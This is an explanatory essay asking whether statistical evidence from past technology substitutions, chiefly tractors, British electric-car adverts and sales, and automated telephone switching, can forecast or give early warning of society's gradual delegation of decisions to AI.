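# Does evidence from past technology substitutions carry over to society's delegation to AI?

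## What is being compared, and when does a difference matter?

Technology substitution is the replacement of one way of doing something with another. Researchers usually measure it by the new method's rising share of use or sales, such as the share of farm work done by tractors or the share of new cars that run on batteries. Delegation to AI means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision that a person or institution used to handle. Delegation to AI has a short record, so some researchers have begun to ask whether the longer record of past substitutions can help predict how it will unfold, and whether statistical warning signs would precede it. The answer depends on how the two processes differ and which differences matter.

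When a farm replaces its horses with a tractor, the substitution can be measured by counting horses and tractors. The farm may keep both for a few years, but the farmer still decides which field to plough and when. In an insurance office, by contrast, clerks might decide whether to pay each claim until the manager lets an AI system settle the small ones. Within months, the system settles most of the large ones too, though the clerks may still sign the letters. An inspector who counted equipment would find no change, even though most of the power to approve or refuse claims has moved to the AI system.

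### The adoption curve

When researchers plot a newcomer's share against time, the line usually looks like a stretched S, with a slow start, a steep middle and a long flattening at the top. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) cites a well-known empirical literature on such curves that goes back at least to 1961. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, built a model on a few simple assumptions and reported that it fitted data from a wide variety of substitutions remarkably well. The usual equation for a curve of this kind, the logistic equation, takes one line:

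dx/dt = b·x·(1 − x)

Here x is the new technology's share, between 0 and 1; dx/dt is how fast that share grows; and b is a constant that sets the pace. While x is small, (1 − x) is close to 1, so the share grows almost exponentially at the rate b. A common reading is that existing users win over new ones, by example or by lowering costs, and at this stage there are many people left to convert. Growth is fastest, at b/4 a year, when the share reaches one half. After that, growth slows because fewer people are left to convert.

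British car sales can illustrate the logistic equation. According to the University of Exeter, electric vehicles made up 0.7% of new car sales in the UK in 2019 and 16.5% in 2023. Their odds (the newcomer's share divided by the share of everything else) therefore rose from about 0.007 to about 0.198, or 28-fold in four years. Under the logistic equation, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by b every year, so b is about 0.83. At that constant rate, a share would climb from 10% to 90% in a little over five years. Any two rising points fit a logistic curve, so this calculation shows how the equation works but is not evidence that British car sales follow it. The figures also measure a flow, which is what buyers newly choose in a given year. The stock, everything in use at one moment, changes later because people keep driving the petrol cars they already own.

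The equation describes a path without explaining why b has its particular value or why it should stay constant. It also contains no threshold, since any share above zero climbs smoothly towards 1 as long as b is positive. An S-shaped record is therefore no evidence that a system passed a tipping point, a threshold past which a change drives itself forward until the system settles in a different state.

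### Critical slowing down

Warning signs concern a system that has not changed yet, so they require another idea: how quickly the system recovers from a disturbance. Suppose the clerks in the insurance office still decide nearly everything and the AI system only fills in for absent staff. In a week of flu, the AI share of decisions jumps from 5% to 20%. The clerks come back, the manager prefers their judgement, and within days the share is near 5% again. Over the following year, the clerks lose practice and two of them leave. The next flu week causes the same jump, but this time the share takes a month to come down. The average share has hardly changed, but the tendency to return to normal has weakened. If that tendency disappears, one more bad week may leave the AI system deciding most claims permanently.

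The recovery rate is how fast a system returns to its usual state after a disturbance. In critical slowing down, that rate falls towards zero as a stable state is about to disappear. In *Early warning signals*, a review of the ecological research, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) define this slowing through the system's dominant eigenvalue, a number that determines how quickly small disturbances die away.

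Outside a laboratory, researchers can seldom observe a single recovery without other disturbances. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, an archaeological study of settlements in the US Southwest, notes that recovery rates are extremely difficult to measure in the real world, and instead uses the traces that slow recovery leaves in data. One trace is lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation of each value in a time series with the one before it. If the office sheds half of any excess each week, half remains the next week, and the lag-1 autocorrelation is about 0.5. If it sheds only a tenth, each week is very much like the last, and the lag-1 autocorrelation is about 0.9.

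The other trace is variance, the spread of the values around their mean. It rises because new shocks add to old ones that have not yet died away. With independent random shocks of the same size, an office that sheds a tenth of its excess each week has about four times the variance of one that sheds half.

One reason to want such signs for AI is the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which holds that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, contrast this with the more familiar abrupt takeover. They argue that the loss could become effectively irreversible, in part because losses in one domain may reinforce losses in another. Because there would be no single moment when things went wrong, the loss may become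 obvious only when it is too late to reverse, so a statistic that changed while people could still act would be very useful.

### Three claims that might carry over

Someone who reasons from tractors or electric cars to AI may be making any of three claims. Each claim depends on different causes, so a difference between those technologies and AI can weaken one claim without affecting the others.

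The simplest claim is about pace. The forecaster borrows a value of b, or a rule of thumb such as "replacements of this kind take thirty years". In a physical substitution, the pace depends on prices, how fast know-how spreads, and capital turnover, the rate at which existing equipment wears out or is scrapped and replaced.

Claims about shape concern whether the change will be smooth or abrupt, and whether it can be reversed. The relevant cause is feedback. *Hidden early-warning signals in scale-free networks* describes systems that have several stable states and return to their current one after a small push. It explains that the shift from one state to another can be sudden when positive feedback is strong. Such shifts often bring hysteresis, which means that undoing a change takes more than reversing the conditions that caused it. For example, a farmer who has sold the horses, planted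 the pasture with wheat and let the harness rot does not go back to horses as soon as fuel is as expensive as it used to be.

The most demanding claim is that statistics would give warning of a large handover to AI. Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, reported slower recovery, rising autocorrelation and rising variance in attention to online adverts for electric cars. Similar signals would appear before a handover to AI only if the system had a stable state to lose and approached that loss slowly, with small disturbances along the way. Somebody would also have to be recording a variable in which the slowing appears.

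Abrupt changes do not always meet those conditions. Boettiger and colleagues describe experiments in which the warning signs did come before a sudden shift, using yeast, cyanobacteria, and a whole lake to which researchers added a predator. They also describe models in which a population collapses suddenly with no slowing, and one in which the variance of a prey population falls as collapse approaches. A large outside shock can also cause a sudden shift without warning. Slowing can also come before a smooth change that has no threshold.

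*Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) explains one way the warning signs can reverse. A stable state is often pictured as a ball at the bottom of a valley. If a slow change flattens the valley, the ball rolls back more and more slowly, and autocorrelation and variance rise. If the change squeezes the valley instead, the walls become steeper while the way out comes closer, and both statistics fall before the switch. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial meltdowns, found no slowing before them and proposed rising variability as a possible sign of systemic risk. In noisy systems, according to *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, a chance disturbance is likely to knock the system out of its old state before it reaches the threshold. So a forecaster could be right, based on a past substitution,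 that delegation to AI will tip abruptly, and still be wrong to expect the same statistics to rise beforehand.

### When a difference blocks the inference

A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that may weaken an inference from one to the other, but not every difference does. Among their many differences from AI systems, tractors burn diesel and have wheels, and neither difference affects whether an insurer will let software settle claims.

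The strength of an analogy depends on the causal role of each similarity and difference, not on how many there are. Textbooks often advise counting them, on the principle that more similarities make an analogy stronger and more differences make it weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why this fails, using the argument that because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, simple life may exist on Mars. Mars today is freezing, like Antarctica, while the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was probably warmer and so resembled Antarctica less. Yet the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, because the similarity it lacks, extreme cold, makes life less likely.

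In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse described an analogy as a table with the familiar case in one column and the unfamiliar case in another. Similarities connect features across the columns, while causal relations connect features within a column. Hesse required that the relations within the familiar case be causal, and that no essential property or causal relation of the familiar case be known to be missing from the unfamiliar one. Her example of failure is the old theory that treated heat as something like a flowing fluid. Hesse held that this analogy became unacceptable once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

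Hesse's condition relies on the word "essential" without allowing for how the analogy is used. Conservation, for example, is essential to some conclusions about fluids and irrelevant to others. Paul Bartha's 2010 account fixes this by starting with the particular inference. It sets two conditions. First, in the familiar case, there must be a clear connection between the features the two cases share and the further feature the reasoner wants to project. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case. Above all, this requires that there be no *critical* disanalogy, meaning that no feature on which the connection depends is known to lack a counterpart.

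Someone might claim that delegation to AI will take decades because the change from horses to tractors did. If the farm change was slow because farmers had no reason to get rid of healthy horses before they grew old, then durability is a critical feature of the comparison. The inference about pace fails if an insurance office has nothing similarly durable to delay the switch. If staff contracts, trained clerks and approved procedures delay it as healthy horses did, the inference may hold despite the other differences between the two cases. A claim about warning signs does not depend on durability in the same way, so the outcome might be different.

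John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general scheme of this sort can work, because he thinks each good analogy depends on a fact specific to its subject. Galileo inferred mountains on the moon from points of light ahead of the advancing sunlight, and the inference was sound because light and shadow behave alike on the moon and on the earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves most analogical arguments without useful criteria, especially when the underlying uniformity is in doubt. That objection applies here, since nobody has settled whether delegation and substitution share a mechanism. But the disagreement makes little practical difference, because on either view we have to find out what drives the process in each case. A difference matters only if it changes a mechanism on which the borrowed claim depends.

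### Knowing enough about the new case

Scientists who extrapolate from animals to people face the same difficulty with higher stakes. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel based his account of extrapolation on their practice. His main example is aflatoxin, a toxin produced by mould. It causes cancer in rats, but studies did not find the effect in mice, and nobody can ethically feed it to people to see whether they are more like rats or mice. According to *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the book, researchers compared the stages by which each species processes the toxin. The early stage is similar in all three, but at a later stage mice detoxify it very effectively, while rats and humans do not. The rat is therefore the better guide, and the many other differences between rats and people do not matter to the argument.

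Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains that two cases can differ at three levels: in the amount of some factor, in the strength of its effect, or in the structure of the mechanism, as when a causal path exists in only one case. This distinction is useful for AI because different kinds of difference require different corrections. If an office replaces its software every two years and a farmer replaces a tractor every fifteen, a forecaster can keep the old model and change the replacement rate. But if delegation opens a causal path that tractors never had, changing the numbers in the old model won't account for it. Khosrowi adds that correcting for amounts is worthwhile only when the cases match in effect strength and mechanism, which investigators tend to assume without checking.

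One objection is that investigators must already know the mechanism in the new case to show that it matches the old one, and if they know that, they can predict the outcome directly, without evidence from tractors. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

He replies that partial knowledge can be enough. His method, which he calls comparative process tracing, is to learn the whole chain of causes in the familiar case and then compare the two cases only at the stages where they are likely to differ in a way that matters. Late stages are especially informative, because if every effect has to pass through one late stage and the two cases agree there, earlier differences don't undermine the comparison and the investigator need not trace them. In the insurance office, one such stage may be the share of claims on which the AI system's recommendation goes through without anyone weighing the case.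 The handover affects who really decides mainly through that share, whatever the software costs and whoever approved it.

Khosrowi thinks the reply works for aflatoxin but less well for most social policy. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten contaminated food and some had developed liver cancer, so the task was to find the cause of an effect doctors had already observed. Policy-makers usually want to predict the effect of something that has not happened yet. Khosrowi's example is free bed nets, which protect against malaria only if people hang them over beds. In some places people fish with them. Before anyone has handed out nets in a region, no data from that region can show which use will prevail. Khosrowi suggests asking people what they would do, but grants that their answers are often unreliable.

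Delegation to AI falls somewhere between these examples. It has begun, so investigators can already study its early stages, including who adopts AI, how quickly, for which tasks, and how often staff overrule it. The late stages that matter most to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, such as an institution becoming unable to take decision-making back from AI, have mostly not happened and may never happen. Steel's reply therefore gives more support to carrying over claims about pace, which investigators can check against present data, than to carrying over claims about irreversibility or warning signs.

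Partial knowledge of how two cases compare can also support a conclusion, though a weaker one than a full match would support. In the aflatoxin research, human cells showed more of the relevant DNA damage than rat cells, and Trott reads Steel as suggesting that the effect in rats sets a lower bound for the effect in people. By the same reasoning, if AI differed from tractors only in having fewer delays, the speed of past substitutions would be a lower bound for the speed of delegation to AI.

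Steel also warns that some interventions change the system they act on, so that a true account of how the system worked beforehand misleads afterwards. His example, taken from the anthropologist James Scott, is an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year. At first nearly everyone gained. But two crops meant a rushed harvest, and landowners found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire workers. Poor villagers lost wages, along with the feasts, harvest bonuses and lenient tenancies that richer farmers had used to secure labour for the next year. Many people expect AI to rearrange institutions in this way. Since physical machines have done this too, the capacity to change surrounding institutions does not by itself set AI apart.

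### The four differences

People compare AI to many things besides tractors and electric cars. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* collects 55 analogies, including a brain, an alien, a parrot, a forklift for the intellect, electricity, a nuclear weapon, a substitute for labour and a usurper of human decision-making authority. The survey treats analogies as more or less suitable for a purpose, not simply as right or wrong. Bartha makes a similar point but sets stricter conditions, because a forecast based on the past can turn out false. For example, electricity may be a fair guide to how long firms need to reorganise around a new technology, but no guide to whether they could later do without it.

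People who doubt that physical substitutions are a guide to AI cite four differences, and each points to a mechanism that can be checked.

- **Tasks and artifacts.** A tractor replaces a horse, whereas an AI system takes over some of the tasks in a job and leaves the rest. If so, there may be no single share x to put in the logistic equation, and no clear moment at which the replacement is complete.
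- **Software.** AI reaches a new user as a download or a subscription, so adoption need not wait for old equipment to wear out. This bears first of all on pace.
- **Improvement during adoption.** The AI system that an office uses in its third year may be far more capable than the one it first approved. The value of b might then drift upwards, and so might the scope of the technology, the set of different uses that it can serve.
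- **Decisions.** The farmer with a tractor still chooses the field. An office that hands over its claims may keep formal authority, the right to decide, while real authority, effective control over what is decided, passes to the system. If the choices handed over come to include how much more to hand over, the process has a feedback that ploughing never had, and that would affect the shape of the change and perhaps its warning signs as well.

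## What has been shown about warning signs in a physical substitution?

Very few researchers have looked for warning signs before a technology substitution. The most detailed attempt is a study of electric-car adverts by Boulton and colleagues at the University of Exeter's Global Systems Institute. According to the university, Boulton had already used daily vegetation data to show that the Amazon rainforest was recovering more slowly from droughts. The team applied the same reasoning to British car buyers. Because the team would welcome a switch to electric cars, it calls the warning signs "early opportunity signals".

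### Five spikes of attention

Auto Trader, Britain's largest online car marketplace, gave the researchers daily view counts for each advert from the start of 2018 to 10 July 2023. They calculated the share of each day's views that went to battery-electric cars. Only about 6% of the adverts on a typical day were for new cars, so the results mainly concern the second-hand market.

In this study, the stable state is the public's habit of looking at petrol and diesel cars. A disturbance is news that temporarily draws people to adverts for electric cars. The researchers found five occasions when the electric share rose at least three standard deviations above its trend. Two came in 2020, when the government announced a ban on new petrol cars from 2035 and later brought it forward to 2030. The third came in September 2021, when a shortage of lorry drivers led to panic buying of fuel. The last two,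 in March and June 2022, coincided with jumps in fuel prices.

After each spike, Boulton and colleagues counted the days until the share had fallen three-quarters of the way back to its earlier level. They used this measure because the first spikes collapsed too quickly to fit a decay curve, which would have given the recovery rate directly. From the second spike onwards, each return took longer than the one before, and the fifth took more than six times as long as the second.

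### From daily views to a p-value

Five spikes are too few for a statistical test, so the researchers also measured lag-1 autocorrelation and variance over the whole period. They did this in four steps.

1. Both statistics assume that a series fluctuates around a fixed level, but interest in electric cars was growing. The researchers therefore calculated a moving average with a bandwidth of 50 days and subtracted it from the daily share. The remainders, called residuals, show how far each day was above or below the recent norm.
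2. They calculated the autocorrelation and variance of the first two years of residuals, moved this two-year window forward by a day, and repeated the calculation until they reached the end of the data. This produced 1,286 values of each statistic.
3. To see whether the values tended to rise, they used Kendall's tau. It compares every value with every later one, and subtracts the proportion of pairs that fall from the proportion that rise. A series that always rises scores 1, one that always falls scores −1, and one with no overall trend scores about 0.
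4. Random data can also drift upwards, especially when neighbouring windows share nearly all their days. To find out how often this happens, they put the residuals in random order 10,000 times and repeated the second and third steps each time. The p-value is the proportion of shuffled series with a higher tau than the real one.

For autocorrelation, tau was 0.758, which means the later value was higher in about 88% of pairs. The p-value was 0.016, so roughly 160 of the 10,000 shuffled series had a steeper trend. For variance, tau was 0.885 and the p-value was below 0.001. Both statistics also rose when the researchers tried other window lengths and amounts of smoothing.

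Boulton and colleagues then divided the market into £5,000 price bands. In the two bands between £10,000 and £20,000, the electric share of views turned sharply upwards from December 2022. Autocorrelation had risen beforehand in both bands (tau 0.536 and 0.509), and so had variance (0.639 and 0.733). A combined series for all electric cars under £35,000 gave similar results. The researchers concluded that these parts of the market may have passed a tipping point.

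The evidence from the price bands is weaker than the evidence from the whole market. The researchers chose these series because they appeared to tip, and the trends across the full range of bands were generally not statistically significant. The algorithm they used to date the turn detects unusually steep stretches in a series, whatever the cause. They also suggest an ordinary cause for the upturn. Sales of new electric cars had jumped in 2020, so many cars came off three-year leases from March 2023. The extra supply pushed second-hand prices down, and more people looked at the adverts.

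### What the referees questioned

In the peer-review exchange published by the journal, referee Lennart Baumgärtner doubted the shuffling test because it discards the data's autocorrelation structure. Boulton and colleagues replied that they did this deliberately to find out what trends could arise by chance.

The reply does not remove the difficulty. If a news story holds people's attention for a week, shuffling scatters those seven days over five years, so the test compares the real series with one in which attention has no memory. But public attention plainly has some memory, and the question is whether that memory increased. A series with constant memory can drift further by accident than a shuffled one, so the real chance of seeing such a trend without any loss of stability is probably higher than 0.016. A stronger test would simulate series with constant memory and similar spikes, then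 count how often they produced the same tau.

Baumgärtner also pointed out that a single spike affects every window that includes it. The first window covers 2018 and 2019 and contains none of the five events, while a window ending in late June 2022 contains four. Variance would therefore have risen even if people's attention had returned to normal equally quickly after each event. The authors conceded that the shocks were not white noise (independent random disturbances of a constant typical size), which these statistics generally require. Their best defence is that both statistics still rose significantly with a narrower smoother that filtered out the spikes.

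The variance may also have risen simply because the electric share grew. If the share doubles and its daily fluctuations double with it, the variance quadruples even though the recovery rate has not changed. Subtracting the trend does not correct for this. Autocorrelation does not depend on the size of the fluctuations, so it is more informative than variance here, but its p-value is weaker.

Boulton and colleagues acknowledged that they could not say whether the trend in return times over five events was significant. By chance alone, the last four return times would fall in rising order one time in 24. The kind of event also changed. The first two spikes followed announcements of bans that were still many years away, while the last three followed trouble at the petrol pumps. Boulton and colleagues argue that they control for such differences by measuring each decline relative to its own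 peak. That adjusts for the size of a disturbance but not for how long it lasts. A ban is announced once, whereas petrol can stay expensive for weeks. If people keep looking at electric cars because fuel is still expensive, the disturbance has not ended, and the return time does not measure recovery.

The second referee, Gianluca Grimalda, asked whether the choice of spikes might be biased, since other rises in fuel prices might not have affected views. The authors agreed that some rises had no clear effect and suggested that press coverage made the difference, because petrol was approaching £2 a litre in June 2022.

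### Where the tipping point comes from

Grimalda's larger question was whether the car market has a tipping point at all. A market might have a range of equilibria, from no electric cars to only electric cars, with no threshold between them. He wrote that it would take "a big leap of faith" to expect a switch to an electric-dominated market on this evidence, and that the claim to have found a crossed tipping point was something of an overstatement. The published paper softened the claim to say that some price ranges may have crossed a tipping point. The University of Exeter was less guarded in its press release, which quotes Boulton calling the result a "strong signal" that drivers are becoming more receptive.

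Boulton and colleagues acknowledge that autocorrelation and variance can rise for other reasons, so readers need independent evidence that a tipping point exists. They take that evidence from Norway, where electric cars already dominate new sales. They also describe feedbacks that could drive such a change. For example, batteries become cheaper as factories make more of them, and charging networks grow with the number of drivers. *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions* makes a similar case for Britain, based on Norway and the earlier replacement of horse-drawn vehicles. But it also lists forces that resist the change, including lobbying by established companies and hostile press campaigns.

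Norway's car market changed quickly, but the authors describe its path as a classic S-curve, which is not evidence of a threshold. Their reading of the British data therefore already relies on an analogy with Norway, and extending the result to AI requires a second analogy.

### What happened to sales afterwards

The data ended in July 2023, so later sales offer a partial check. Stone, in *UK second-hand EV sales double to reach record market share*, reported that electric cars made up 1.8% of UK used-car sales in the third quarter of 2023, after their sales had doubled in a year. Two years later the share was 4.0%, according to *Used EV market enjoys record uptake* by the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT), the British motor industry's trade body. Mehr News, an Iranian news agency, reported SMMT's figure of 4.8% for the third quarter of 2026 in *Boom in the used electric car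 market in England due to expensive fuel* (2026, in Persian).

Sales of used electric cars nearly tripled in three years, so interest in them was not just a fad. But annual growth slowed from about 100% to 44% and then 23%. In the second quarter of 2026, petrol and diesel cars still made up almost nine in ten used car sales, according to SMMT's *Used car market returns to growth as EV sales accelerate* (2026). In a runaway substitution, growth would not normally slow while the new technology's share was still below 5%.

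Supply may explain the slowdown, however, because a used electric car must have been sold new some years earlier. According to Mehr News, Auto Trader found that demand for used electric cars in October 2026 was 38.1% higher than a year before, while supply had grown by only 11.5%. Broker News (2026) reported that dealers at a trade meeting in July 2026 said the market was at a tipping point, although they make their living selling these cars. The sales record therefore neither confirms nor refutes the study.

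In the spring of 2026, the market had another shock of the kind the researchers had studied. Bodyshop Magazine's *Used car market returns to growth* reported that used electric sales were 111% higher in April and 58% higher in May than a year earlier, as conflict in the Middle East raised fuel prices. The sales figures in Car Dealer Magazine's *UK used car market flat in Q1 but EV sales surge* imply an electric share of about 4.3% in the first quarter. The share rose to 5.5% in the second quarter and fell to 4.8% in the third, close to the earlier trend. That looks more like a market returning to its path than one that had left its old state, but quarterly totals are too coarse to measure how quickly it returned. Daily advert views for 2026 would give a much better test, but Auto Trader owns the advert data and does not publish it, so outsiders cannot easily repeat or extend the original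 analysis.

### Looking and buying

Even if every objection were answered, the study would have found slowing in which adverts people view, not in which cars they buy. Someone can open an advert in seconds and still keep their petrol car for another ten years. According to Boulton and colleagues, electric cars accounted for 7% of advert enquiries on Auto Trader in 2023, almost four times their share of used sales that autumn, although the site's figure includes some new cars. They add in the *Supplement to Early opportunity signals of a tipping point* that some views of very expensive electric cars may come from people with no intention of buying.

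The study measures views of adverts partly because they respond to events faster than sales do. Its authors expect a tipping point in sales to follow one in attention, but they did not test this. The main evidence for warning signs in a physical substitution therefore comes from behaviour that people can start and stop with almost no effort or expense. In that respect, looking at adverts is more like trying out an AI system than replacing a horse. This may help the comparison with AI, but it also means that the result cannot show how equipment that wears out slowly affects the warning signs.

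### Other tests

Only one other study seems to have tested these statistics on a technology substitution, and it also concerns electric cars. Mercure, Lam and colleagues (2025) analysed new-car sales in *Evidence of a cascading positive tipping point towards electric vehicles*, and their team includes all three people who wrote the Auto Trader study. In the University of Exeter's *'Tipping point' to electric vehicles reached in Europe and China*, Lenton says the work shows such signals "for the first time in market data".

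The researchers took the monthly share of petrol and diesel cars in new sales and ended the series at the start of 2020, when that share began to fall abruptly in Europe and China. After removing the trend, they measured autocorrelation and variance in a moving window of 66 months, half the length of the series. Both measures rose in China and in the combined figures for Germany, the UK and France. Neither rose consistently in the United States, where no abrupt fall followed.

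The American result supports the method, since a statistic that rose everywhere would be useless as a warning. But it is a single case, and forecasters need to know how often the statistics rise in markets that then don't change. The researchers also knew which markets had changed, and when, before they calculated the statistics. The European result looks less uniform country by country. In an earlier version of the analysis, Global Tipping Points' *Resilience change prior to the EV transition tipping point* (2023), both statistics rose in the UK, France and China, but the change in Germany's autocorrelation was "not convincing".

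Mercure and colleagues support their conclusion with a simulation in which electric cars come to dominate Europe and China by 2050. The simulation assumes that buyers are more likely to choose a technology the larger its market share, so it can show what follows from this feedback but is not independent evidence that the feedback is strong enough in reality.

They define a tipping point as the moment from which a country's fleet moves towards electric dominance without further intervention or changes in policy. British new-car sales show how difficult it is to identify that moment. Primary Ignition's *SMMT reports UK car registrations up 5.4% to 152,730 in October* (2026) gives an electric share of 26.6% for the year to date, against a legal target of 33%. The SMMT, a trade body, says manufacturers spent billions on discounts and other incentives to reach that share. It wants lower targets,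 so it has reason to stress the cost. But with a target that rises every year, nobody can observe what buyers would do without one.

Nobody appears to have published a test of these statistics on a completed technology substitution. Neither team looked for slowing in Norway's record, which is the closest to a completed substitution among electric cars. Bartha requires a clear connection within the familiar case, and for warning signs that connection is still uncertain among cars, even before considering any difference between cars and AI.

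Older substitutions may not provide the missing evidence. The analysis of new-car sales used 132 monthly figures from before the break. The numbers of farm horses and tractors were often recorded only once a year, so the same design would require 132 years of data.

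## Did earlier technologies replace whole artifacts while AI replaces only tasks?

Records of farm horses and tractors are too sparse to reveal warning signs but detailed enough to test the first claimed difference, that a tractor replaces a whole horse while AI takes over only part of a job. In the insurance office, an AI system might read each claim form and draft the reply, while a clerk still phones the customer and inspects the damage. If AI never replaces a whole job, the S-shaped curves of past substitutions may be a poor guide to it.

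The contrast comes largely from hindsight, because it compares what the tractor had achieved after fifty years with what AI has achieved in its first few. The machines an American farmer could buy in 1920 did only some of a horse's work, and he had to decide whether that was worth the price.

### A tractor for wheat but not for corn

A tractor pulls or drives the implements that plough, plant, weed and harvest, so its usefulness depends on how many of those operations it can do. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, traced how that number grew. Ford's Fordson of 1917 was small and cheap, worked with the ploughs and harrows farmers already owned, and accounted for three-quarters of American tractor sales by the early 1920s. But it sat low to the ground and its wheels were a fixed distance apart, so it would have crushed growing corn if a farmer had tried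 to weed between the rows with it.

A 1922 study that Gross cites found that tractors of this type could do 77% of the field operations in growing common grains, but only 38% in row crops such as corn. The remaining operations on a corn farm needed four to six horses, while five or six horses could work the whole farm without a tractor. A corn farmer who bought a tractor could therefore sell one or two horses at best, and perhaps none.

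It may seem odd that a machine able to do 38% of the operations saved almost no horses. The reason is that a farm needs enough horses for its most demanding operation, not for the average one. Suppose that ploughing takes six horses, weeding the corn takes five, and nothing else takes more than two. A tractor that only ploughs reduces the farm's needs from six horses to five. If it can weed as well, the number falls to two, and if it can do everything, to zero. In symbols, if operation i needs hᵢ horses, the farm has to keep

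H = max hᵢ

where the maximum runs over the operations that the tractor cannot do. Covering more operations lowers H only if it removes the largest remaining h. Horses also eat whether or not they work, so a farmer saves little by giving them less to do.

International Harvester, a maker of farm machinery, set out to build a tractor that could do the missing operations. In 1921 the company's executives voted to stop funding the project, and only a special fund set aside by the president kept it going. The tractor, called the Farmall, went on sale in 1925. It stood high enough to clear the crop, its wheels adjusted to the width of the rows, and a rotating shaft powered the implements behind it. Rivals soon copied the design.

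Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, report that general-purpose tractors (the Farmall and its imitators) rose from 38% of American tractor sales in 1935 to 85% in 1940. Gross's figures suggest an earlier change. He used serial numbers to reconstruct the output of the four largest makers and found that general-purpose models made up over 85% of it between 1933 and 1940. Factory output and domestic sales are different quantities, but the gap between the figures is wide enough to leave the timing uncertain by a few years.

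### What happened in the counties

If farmers held off on tractors because tractors couldn't do some of their tasks, tractors should have spread in wheat areas before corn areas. Gross tested this with census data from more than 1,000 counties in twelve Midwestern states. Between 1925 and 1930, each additional percentage point of farmland in wheat was associated with an additional 0.4-point rise in the percentage of farms with a tractor, while the amount of corn made no difference. Between 1930 and 1940 the pattern reversed, and the corn states caught up to within two percentage points of the wheat states. The 1940 census data on the age of each farm's newest tractor show the same order. Farms in wheat counties were much more likely to have one built before 1930, and farms in corn counties were much more likely to have one built after 1935.

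The historian Sally Clarke offered another explanation, that corn farmers could not get credit until the government's New Deal programmes of the 1930s. Gross points out that by 1930 about 80% of Midwestern farms had a car but only 25% had a tractor. North and South Dakota also led the country in adopting tractors despite foreclosure rates near 50%. The pattern holds when he allows for farm size, debt, the number of horses and New Deal spending. The mechanical corn harvester does not explain it either, since at most 10.3% of Iowa farms had one in 1940, when 55.3% had a tractor.

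The early 1920s fit the theory less well. Until 1925, tractors spread about as fast in the corn states of Iowa and Illinois as in the wheat states of North Dakota and Kansas. The Fordson was poorly suited to corn, so something must also have limited adoption on wheat farms. The limit may have been the need for a combine harvester, which used a tractor for power. Olmstead and Rhode cite research showing that a tractor's profitability in the wheat belt depended on whether the farmer also bought a combine. If so, wheat farms also had a task that the tractor alone did not cover.

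Gross estimates that if the early models had spread as quickly in corn regions as in wheat regions, tractor adoption in the Midwest would have been 25.7% higher in 1930, at roughly 31% of farms instead of about 25%. By his rough calculation, the labour saved each year would have equalled about a tenth of the region's farm employment. The estimate assumes that the two kinds of region differed only in the tasks the early models couldn't do, and evidence from the early 1920s gives some reason to doubt this. He thinks new capabilities explain when adoption takes off in a region, but are only one of several influences on its pace afterwards.

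Many farmers bought tractors before tractors could do all the work of horses. In 1940, according to Olmstead and Rhode, 18.6% of American farms had both tractors and draft animals, about four-fifths of all farms with tractors. A tractor let a farmer finish ploughing while the weather held, which could justify the purchase even if the farmer kept every horse. The tasks that tractors could not do therefore delayed the disappearance of horses more than they delayed the adoption of tractors.

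### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

A farmer who bought a Fordson tractor could hitch it to his old plough, but some replacements are harder because the tasks around the automated one have to change too. In early telephone exchanges, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a machine to do this. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and finished replacing local operators in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, asked why the replacement took so long, given that AT&T had plenty of capital and made its own equipment.

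Connecting a call is a narrow task, but AT&T had built its business around the people who did it. Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who did not know how to reach someone. Before it could automate, the company needed new handsets, directories and accounting methods, and it had to teach the public to dial. It also needed a new kind of telephone number for large cities, where callers asked for an exchange by name. AT&T matched letters to the digits on the dial so that people could dial the start of the name. According to the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, Bell managers also valued the flexibility of human operators and disliked passing work on to customers.

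Feigenbaum and Gross use a small model to show how such connections can prevent a firm from starting. Suppose an activity such as billing costs 1 unit before any savings. Automating the switching saves α/2, and automating the billing saves another α/2. There is also a saving of β whenever both use the same method, manual or automatic, because they fit together. The cost of the activity is then:

- 1 − β if both are manual
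- 1 − α/2 if only the switching is automatic
- 1 − α − β if both are automatic

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, for example, these costs are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.65. Automating only the switching makes the firm worse off, even if the equipment is free, while automating everything cuts the cost by almost a quarter. A firm that considers one task at a time will never start automating if β is greater than α/2.

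The difficulty at AT&T lay in the links between switching and the rest of the business. People who say that AI replaces only tasks usually have a different obstacle in mind, which is that a job bundles several tasks and the machine can do only some of them. Feigenbaum and Gross considered that explanation for AT&T and rejected it, because the company was able to separate the operators' other duties and give them to other workers.

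Those links explain only part of the ninety years. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s failed because the machines neither saved money nor improved the service, and it took another decade for them to match operators for speed and accuracy. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of the delay after 1919 to the size of local markets. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so the cost of manual switching grew much faster than the number of customers. Small towns therefore gained very little from automation compared with big cities. By 1940, 98% of the fifty largest cities in the sample had wholly or partly automated, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500.

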